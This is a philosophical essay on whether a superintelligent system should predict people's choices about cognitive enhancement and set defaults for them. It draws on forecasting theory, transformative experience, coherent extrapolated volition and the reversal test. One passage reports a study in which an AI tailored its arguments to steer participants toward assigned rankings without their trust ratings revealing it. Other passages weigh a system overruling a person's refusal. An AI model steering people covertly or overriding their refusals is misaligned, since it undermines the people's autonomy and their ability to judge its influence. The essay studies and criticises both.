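Economists had faced the same problem with public forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can look for a forecast that will be true once people have reacted to it, instead of correcting it forever.

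Suppose that 55 percent of a town would accept enhancement if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point above 50 in a published forecast persuades another half a percent of the town to accept. If the forecaster publishes 55 percent, 57.5 percent will accept, and if she publishes 57.5 percent, 58.75 percent will. But if she publishes 60 percent, exactly 60 percent will accept. Simon proved, as did Grunberg and Modigliani, that a forecast that stays correct once published exists if the result stays within fixed limits and doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes.

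To find the correct public forecast, the forecaster also has to know how far people will believe her. If the town took the forecast half as seriously, publishing 60 percent would lead 57.5 percent to accept. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, considers this knowledge a demanding requirement in Grunberg and Modigliani's model. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even well-behaved model economies may have no correct public forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

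Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors who join a bank run because they expect others to withdraw their money are trackers. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a jam are hermits. He finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she may be able to make a correct public forecast even when she couldn't have made a correct private one.

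Enhancement could attract both kinds of people. Someone afraid of falling behind her colleagues will want it more if most people are forecast to accept, while someone who wants an advantage over others will want it less. If most people are trackers, a widely believed forecast that 90 percent will accept might come true, but so might a forecast of 10 percent. A superintelligence that published either forecast would help decide the result.

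The economists' solution works for crowds because the share of people who accept can be anything from 0 to 100 percent, whereas one person can only accept or refuse. Dom does the opposite of whatever the system tells him he will do, so neither prediction can come true. It could tell him there is a 50 percent chance he will accept, which might be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do about him.

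In *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, Coghill (2023) describes MacKay's view of a forecast about a person that will come true if she believes it. MacKay agreed that she would be right to believe the forecast, but she would not be wrong to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would make it false. The forecast therefore lacks what he called an unconditional claim to her assent.

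Coghill objects that Ana may be unable to disbelieve the prediction. He never has beans with his cooked breakfast at a hotel, so if someone predicted this to him, he would believe the prediction and it would be correct. This seems right about people with firm views. If Ana has a firm view, the system can safely tell her that she will say yes, and she may simply agree. If she is undecided, MacKay's point matters more. She doesn't have to accept the forecast as a fact about herself. Keeping the prediction secret makes it more likely to come true, but gives her no chance to respond to it.

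How people respond to a forecast seems to depend on what it is about. *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?* reports an experiment that told a varied national sample either how much public support three policies had or how likely each was to pass. News of low support made people less favorable to a policy, but news of high support didn't make them more favorable. The probabilities had no effect on their attitudes. Telling Ana what other people have chosen might therefore influence her more than telling her how likely she is to accept. But the probabilities in the experiment were about whether a policy would pass, and people may care much more about a forecast of their own behavior.

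### Whether asking is any better

A defender of personalized defaults can reply that questions influence people too. Any question has a particular wording, lists one option first and reaches the person in a particular mood. If Clara has no settled view, the way the system asks will help produce one, so it is unclear why her answer should count for more than a default she kept.

The reply is right that asking people doesn't simply uncover an existing preference, but a personalized default influences people in a way that hides its own mistakes. It pushes each person toward the choice the system predicted for her, which makes the predictions look more accurate. If a badly worded question led an extra 5 people in 100 to say yes, it would push people toward yes whether the system expected them to accept or refuse, so it wouldn't generally make the predictions look better. Researchers can also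 detect the wording bias by reversing the wording for a random half of the people.

Asking loses this advantage if the system also tailors the conversation to the person. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. No ranking was clearly best. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned without regard to the participant's own. For half the participants, it tailored its arguments to their demographic details and values, without changing the evidence or the recommendation.

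Of the people who heard tailored arguments, 59.2 percent reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent of the others. Tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move toward the AI's recommendation. Matching the AI's speaking style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings.

People noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced by it, but they didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. Those who started further from its recommendation moved more toward it, even though they thought its advice less correct. Asking users whether they trust a system or find its advice convincing may therefore not reveal that it is steering them. But the participants had little reason to hold firm views about three anonymous companies, and people with strong convictions about their own minds might be much harder to move.

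A system with detailed information about Ana could explain enhancement in terms of the book she hopes to finish. If it had predicted that she would accept, her acceptance would be weak evidence that the prediction was right, because an explanation that focused on how much she loves the mind she already has might just as easily have persuaded her to refuse.

A possible remedy comes from drug trials, where researchers often keep both patients and doctors from knowing who has received the real drug, so that their expectations don't affect the results. Similarly, one system could predict Ana's answer and keep the prediction secret, while a second system that had not seen it explained the procedure and asked her. The second system could give her the best case for each side, in random order. If people who heard the case for enhancement first accepted much more often than people who heard it second,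 the designers would know that many answers depended on the order.

Even then, Clara might have answered differently if the conversation had gone another way. But she would have spent it considering whether she wanted to change her mental abilities, and her answer would probably be based partly on her own reasons. If the system sets a default for her without asking, the outcome depends on its prediction.

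## Predicting a choice that would change the person who makes it

An employee who ends up in the wrong pension plan still wants the same things from a pension afterwards, and a passenger in the wrong seat still prefers the window. Enhancement is different because Ana has never made a similar choice before and because the procedure may change what she cares about. If it does, she will judge the result by different values from the ones she has today. Even a superintelligence that foresaw everything Ana would ever think would have to decide whether to go by her opinion now or her opinion later.

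People's values change without surgery too. *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* describes someone who feels lucky at 20 to land a job with frequent travel, but at 40 strongly prefers to travel only occasionally. That change takes twenty years, while the procedure might change someone's values in an afternoon. The system would also cause the change it predicts.

### What Ana can't know in advance

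The philosopher L. A. Paul's influential 2014 book describes two ways an experience can change a person. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, which she couldn't have learned otherwise. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences, her goals or the way she sees the world. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is probably only epistemically transformative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Having a child, Paul's main example, is both. Her book opens with a choice about whether to become a vampire. Ana couldn't know beforehand what that would be like, and a vampire who recommended it would be judging it by a vampire's preferences, not her current ones.

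Paul thinks such experiences make rational choice difficult. In *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) sets out Paul's argument. A rational person evaluates an option by judging how good each possible outcome would be, multiplying that by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose Ana values her present life at 50. She thinks enhancement has a 70 percent chance of giving her a life she would value at 80, and a 30 percent chance of giving her one she would value at 20. Enhancement is then worth 62, so she should accept. Paul objects that Ana has no way to arrive at the 80 or the 20. To value a life properly, Ana would have to imagine what living it would be like, and she can't imagine thinking with a mind she has never had.

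Several philosophers reply that Ana can estimate these values without imagining the life. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa describe a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can say what it is like. Looking would be sensible. If a million volunteers had the procedure and nearly all of them reported better lives, Ana could use their reports in the same way. New experiences also tend to resemble old ones, and *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that these resemblances often give people enough partial knowledge to choose rationally. Ana knows what it is like to understand a proof that baffled her the week before, and enhancement might involve more of that. Villiger cites a meta-analysis that found people's forecasts of their own feelings to be no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. This finding counts against Paul, although people might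 forecast badly in both cases.

The volunteers' reports help less if Ana is unlike them. The philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't conclude that her chance is 50 percent. Ana would similarly need to know that she isn't an exception. A superintelligence could help with this, since it might know which of her traits matter.

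Paul would still object to Ana's relying on its figures. Villiger explains that on Paul's view, even someone who miraculously knew the right value of a life without imagining it wouldn't be choosing authentically. This standard seems too demanding. A patient who agrees to an operation because others were pleased with it has made her own choice, and Ana could do the same. The harder problem is that the reports come from people the procedure has changed, as with the vampire.

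Paul's own solution is for Ana to ask whether she wants to discover what enhancement is like, even if it turns out badly. The system could probably predict her answer, because it depends on her curiosity now. But Villiger notes that this approach doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, and Ana may be in that position. If everyone she works with is enhanced, being the only person who can't follow the conversation may also be unlike anything she has known.

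### Three defaults for Ben

Suppose the system can offer Ben two procedures. The first improves only his memory. The second also improves his reasoning, so much that he would lose interest in the choir he has sung in for twenty years and spend his evenings on mathematics.

Today Ben would refuse both procedures because he wrongly believes that surgeons make room for new memories by erasing old ones. If he understood how they work, he would accept the first but still refuse the second, because he loves the choir. Yet if the surgeons performed the second, he would be delighted, and happier than either alternative would have made him.

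| What the system predicts | Ben's default |
|---|---|
| What he would say if asked today | No procedure |
| What he would choose if he understood the facts | Better memory |
| What he would be most pleased with afterwards | Better memory and reasoning |

All three predictions are correct, so making the system more accurate won't settle which one to use. Whoever makes that decision also decides Ben's default.

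Under the first default, a simple factual mistake keeps him from getting a better memory. The other two avoid this problem by departing, in very different ways, from what he would say.

### Approval that the procedure produces

A surgeon may reassure a nervous patient by telling her that nearly everyone is glad afterwards. For a knee operation, this is good evidence, because a new knee doesn't change what she wants from her knees. But Ben's second procedure itself makes people glad they had it. Suppose 99 in 100 people are pleased with it afterwards, whatever they wanted before. An operation that did nothing except make people glad they'd had it could produce the same result. We would therefore learn something about the procedure from Ben's approval, but almost nothing about Ben.

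Some of this approval may still deserve respect. Perhaps the enhanced Ben can follow proofs that were beyond him and sees that they are worth his evenings. He would then have learned something, much as an adult who learns to read discovers what she was missing. But perhaps the surgery only dulled his feeling for music. He might be equally pleased either way, so the system would have to look at his reasons and at whether Ben as he is today would find any of them convincing.

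Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, point out that children's minds change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. They suggest that adults might also benefit from continuing to grow intellectually, even if they became rather different people. This is a fair objection to the view that such a change must be a kind of death. But a small child has few settled commitments to lose and can't be asked whether it would like to become an adult, whereas Ben has been singing for twenty years and can say what he thinks.

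The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he ever loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. If Ben felt that way about music, he would regard the enhanced man's gratitude as a stranger's. Rebecca Chan, who wrote the Stanford entry, has suggested that someone can literally remain the same person while losing the practical identity that makes a future life matter to him. In experiments she cites, people considered moral character and personality the most central parts of who they are, and saw unwanted changes as more drastic than wanted ones. Ben might therefore still feel much like himself with a better memory, but he would not if a procedure altered his conscience.

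Richard Pettigrew tries to take both the earlier and the later person into account. He faced this question when deciding whether to adopt a child, because his values then might favor staying childless and his values as a parent might favor parenthood. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* proposes that someone in this position should treat himself as a group of selves with different values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew weights and combines the values of past, present and future selves.

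In a simplified example with two selves, Ben today values his present life at 6 and the life he would have after the second procedure at 2. If he had the procedure, he would value his new life at 9. If he didn't, he would still value his present life at 6, so leaving him alone scores 6. With equal weights on his present and future selves, the procedure scores 5.5, the average of 2 and 9, so he should stay as he is. If his future self instead gets three-quarters of the weight, because he has many more years ahead of him, the procedure scores 7.25 and he should have it. The procedure scores higher than leaving him alone when the future self's weight is above four-sevenths, or about 57 percent.

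Even a perfect prediction of Ben wouldn't determine which weights the system should use. Pettigrew at least sets the weights himself when he decides about adoption, whereas a system that books Ben's procedure sets them for Ben. Pettigrew (2021) remarks in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have discussed at length the problem changing preferences pose for rational choice, but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy.

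Paul has two objections to Pettigrew's method. First, it treats a person's future self like another member of a committee, when the difficulty is that the two are supposed to be the same person. Second, it assumes that a rating means the same thing before and after the change. If enhancement simply made people more enthusiastic about everything, Ben's future 9 might be no better than his present 6. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, but it is unclear whether this or any other method works.

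### What Ben would want if he knew more

Informed choice looks safer because it starts from what Ben values now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) explains the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred has decided on box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew what was inside.

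Someone who wanted to help Fred could advise him to ask for box B, or could open both boxes and let him look. She could also hand him box B, destroy box A, or move the diamond into box A without telling him. Or she could let him make the mistake, so that he is more careful next time. Several of these would get Fred the diamond, but they give him very different amounts of say. In Ben's case, the equivalent of opening the boxes would be telling him that the surgeons don't erase anything.

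Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to that person. The distance is short if the person would readily agree once he heard it explained, medium if he would need a long education first, and long if he would find it incomprehensible. Ben's volition for a better memory is at a short distance. His volition for the second procedure is at a long distance if only an enhanced mind could understand why mathematics is worth giving up the choir for.

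Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should initially aim to do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict or are too hard to predict, it should leave options open. Yudkowsky had in mind the future of the species. He suggested that such a system should set a few background rules and not manage individual lives, so he might well object to it scheduling a person's surgery.

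Someone could still use Yudkowsky's method to predict one person's informed choice, but the method is circular when the choice is about enhancement. Yudkowsky says that thinking faster also covers thinking smarter, with more neurons if necessary. To find out whether Ben would want a better brain, the system would have to imagine him with one and ask that version of him. This amounts to relying on his later endorsement, except that the operation is imaginary. The system can avoid the problem by considering only facts and arguments that Ben could follow with the mind he has now.

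Even then, Ben may not be able to learn everything that matters. Villiger quotes the philosopher David Sobel, who wrote in 1994 that an experience can make a person appreciate the importance of facts they already knew. If Ben can fully appreciate better reasoning only by having it, he can't be fully informed before he is enhanced. A workable version of informed choice would be the choice he would make with the best understanding he could get beforehand.

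Yudkowsky's paper includes exchanges with early critics. Samantha Atkins asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of having an outside system fix what people couldn't. Christian Rovner worried that the extrapolated wishes of a majority could be used to coerce individuals. Yudkowsky admitted that his design did not rule this out, but replied that a collective system could later hand decisions to individuals, while one that began with individuals could never change the rules for how their wishes interact. He also thought that if he wrote ten rights into the system himself, he would get at least three wrong.

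His answer may be reasonable for choosing a first system, when nobody knows which rules are best, but it doesn't protect Ben. If most people's extrapolated wishes favored enhancing everyone, the system could in principle enhance Ben even if he would refuse no matter how much he knew. It would then no longer be predicting his choice. Yudkowsky understands why someone would mind. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he calls himself strongly individualistic and says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to act on his behalf.

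### After Ben has said no

Suppose the system books the memory procedure, and Ben cancels it because he thinks it would erase his childhood. The system correctly predicts that he would accept if he understood the procedure. A defender could compare him to Fred and argue that Ben has refused an operation that destroys memories, which nobody was offering. That is partly right, since his refusal doesn't show that he objects to the real procedure, but he hasn't agreed to it either. If the surgeons went ahead, the system would be overruling him, even if it had a good reason.

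The system could instead explain the procedure and offer him the choice again. If he followed the explanation and still refused, either the prediction was wrong or "understood" meant more than following the explanation. In the second case, the system could treat every refusal as a sign that he hadn't yet understood, and then no refusal could count against its prediction.

Yudkowsky thinks that between friends, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too inclined to interfere for each other's good. He says a superintelligence calls for different precautions, and that a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would hardly be helping him.

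His two reasons might not apply to a well-intentioned system that predicted perfectly. But the father in Enoch's example understands the risk of salt and still wants it, and his authority over his own dinner doesn't depend on how well his daughter predicts his choices. Ben has a stronger case for being left alone than Fred has for getting his wish, because Fred's wish would kill him, while Ben would only keep the memory he has always had.

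Booking the memory procedure before Ben had said anything, and letting him cancel, would be less serious. But one sentence in the notice could correct his mistake, and a system meant to keep him informed would have no good reason to leave it out.

### Whether Ben only prefers what he already has

Ben might refuse even if he has the facts right. Bostrom and Ord argue that much opposition to enhancing intelligence may come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is how things already are. They describe a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2 percent preferred their own service and 5.7 percent preferred the other group's. In the second, 58.3 percent preferred their own and 5.8 percent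 preferred the more reliable service. It is unlikely that both groups already happened to have the service that suited them.

Wording can influence people just as strongly. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord cite, people chose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600. When one program was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble. When the same program was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 percent preferred it. Doctors and patients choosing between surgery and radiation for lung cancer also answered differently depending on whether they heard about survival or death. Ben's answer might similarly depend on whether the system tells him that 95 in 100 patients keep their old interests or that 5 in 100 lose them.

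Bostrom and Ord propose a test for people who think that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall. They should consider whether lowering it would be good. Most will say no, which commits them to thinking that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. Few levels can have that property, so it would be surprising if the present one did. Bostrom and Ord conclude that these people need to explain why it does, and that if they can't, we should suspect status quo bias.

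Sometimes there is a good explanation. If everyone grew four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes and vehicles designed for the current range of heights, with no obvious benefit. For intelligence, Bostrom and Ord consider four possible explanations and find them weak:

- Evolution may already have found the best level. But it selected for reproduction in a very different environment, and reproducing is not the same as living well.
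- The transition may be costly. But people would pay that cost once, and the benefits would last.
- Enhancement may be risky. But it may also bring gains nobody expects. A tribe of early hominids debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen poetry or music.
- A very large change may benefit only the different person who results from it. But this applies much less to small and moderate enhancements.

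They add a second test to deal with any remaining doubts. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and surely people should take it. Years later the poison begins to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. But doing nothing leaves them as they would have been if they had taken the therapy without ever being poisoned. If that outcome is good, the therapy would have been worth taking even without the poison.

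These tests are powerful if Ben claims that a better memory would make his life worse. He wouldn't want a slightly worse memory, and he wouldn't damage his brain to cancel out a natural improvement, so it is hard to see why his current memory should be ideal.

The best reply is that Ben needn't claim this, because he may simply be attached to his own mind, as people are to things they don't consider the best of their kind. Bostrom and Ord allow for such attachments. They describe an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90 percent declined to trade. Bostrom and Ord say this reluctance may not have been irrational if the students had grown fond of their mugs. Their argument is mainly about whether enhancement has good consequences, and they leave open whether there are moral limits on how people bring those consequences about. Ben could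 accept their argument and still refuse to let anyone operate on his mind, whether to improve or worsen it. He could also let the poison wear off, because nobody would be operating on him.

The tests also support the first procedure more than the second, since Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a note that the tests are less conclusive about very large changes. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think, and that the people it challenges can meet the burden of proof in a way they overlook.

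Even if Ben's refusal comes from status quo bias, the obvious remedy is to ask him whether he would like a slightly worse memory and let him think about his answer. The same bias casts doubt on Ana's default. In another study, people deciding how to invest an inheritance were far more likely to choose an option if they heard that much of the money was already in it. Once the system books Ana's procedure, having it becomes the existing plan, and she may keep the booking for the same reason Ben keeps his memory as it is. A supporter of personalized defaults can't dismiss Ben's refusal as status quo bias and also treat Ana's silence as agreement.

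### Which mistake is worse

The system can make two mistakes with the memory procedure. It can enhance someone who would have refused, or fail to enhance someone who would have accepted. Suppose either mistake leaves the person worse off by 10 a year for as long as it lasts, and that both people have 40 years left to live.

If the system reminds everyone once a year that the procedure is available, and someone who wants it has a 50 percent chance of replying each time, she will wait two years on average and lose 20. If surgeons can't undo the procedure, someone enhanced by mistake loses 400. The system should then book the procedure only if the chance that the person would accept is above 400/420, or about 95 percent. If someone who would want the procedure is left alone and never hears about it, she also loses 400, and the threshold falls to 50 percent. The case for leaving people alone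 when in doubt therefore depends heavily on whether the system keeps reminding them that the procedure is available, and a system that can remind them can also ask them at the start.

Surgeons might learn to reverse the procedure, which would make the first mistake less serious. But only Ben is entitled to ask for the reversal, and after the more powerful procedure he is happy with his mathematics. He would refuse to go back, even though his friends in the choir may think that something terrible has happened.

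This would also bias a system that measured its mistakes by counting complaints. It would receive almost none from people it had enhanced, and some from people it had left alone who later wished they had been offered the chance. The system would therefore favor enhancing more people, including those who would have objected most strongly beforehand.

Like the young Russian, Ben could try to protect himself by leaving instructions that the surgeons should reverse the procedure if he ever loses interest in music, whatever he says at the time. But following those instructions would mean operating on a contented man against his will, which is at least as troubling as enhancing Ben without asking him.

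Yudkowsky originally proposed in his paper that the system should need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. The harder a future self was to understand, the less its wishes would count as a reason to act. He wrote that if our distant descendants might love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. Before finishing the paper, he decided that these rules might make a first system too hard to improve, and moved them to a list of features that people might want later. They still seem sensible for individuals. If the enhanced Ben would be horrified by the operation, that is a strong reason not to operate, but if he would be pleased, that is a much weaker reason to go ahead, because the operation would have helped to produce his pleasure.

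Leaving someone alone can be the worse mistake when the chance won't come again. If the procedure worked only before the age of 30, a woman who ignored every message until then would lose the chance to have it, and she might never know how much she had missed. The system should then tell her about the deadline and try harder to reach her. It would have to guess what she would choose only if it couldn't get an answer in time.

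When there is no deadline, surgeons could enhance people gradually. Ben might accept a slightly better memory, live with it for a year and then decide whether to go further. He could still end up leaving the choir, because small steps can add up to a transformation that nobody would have agreed to at the start. The Stanford entry describes love as changing people little by little until, decades later, they look back and find that they could never have imagined the change. But the system could ask Ben at each step, when he would still remember the previous step, and he could stop while he still cared about singing.
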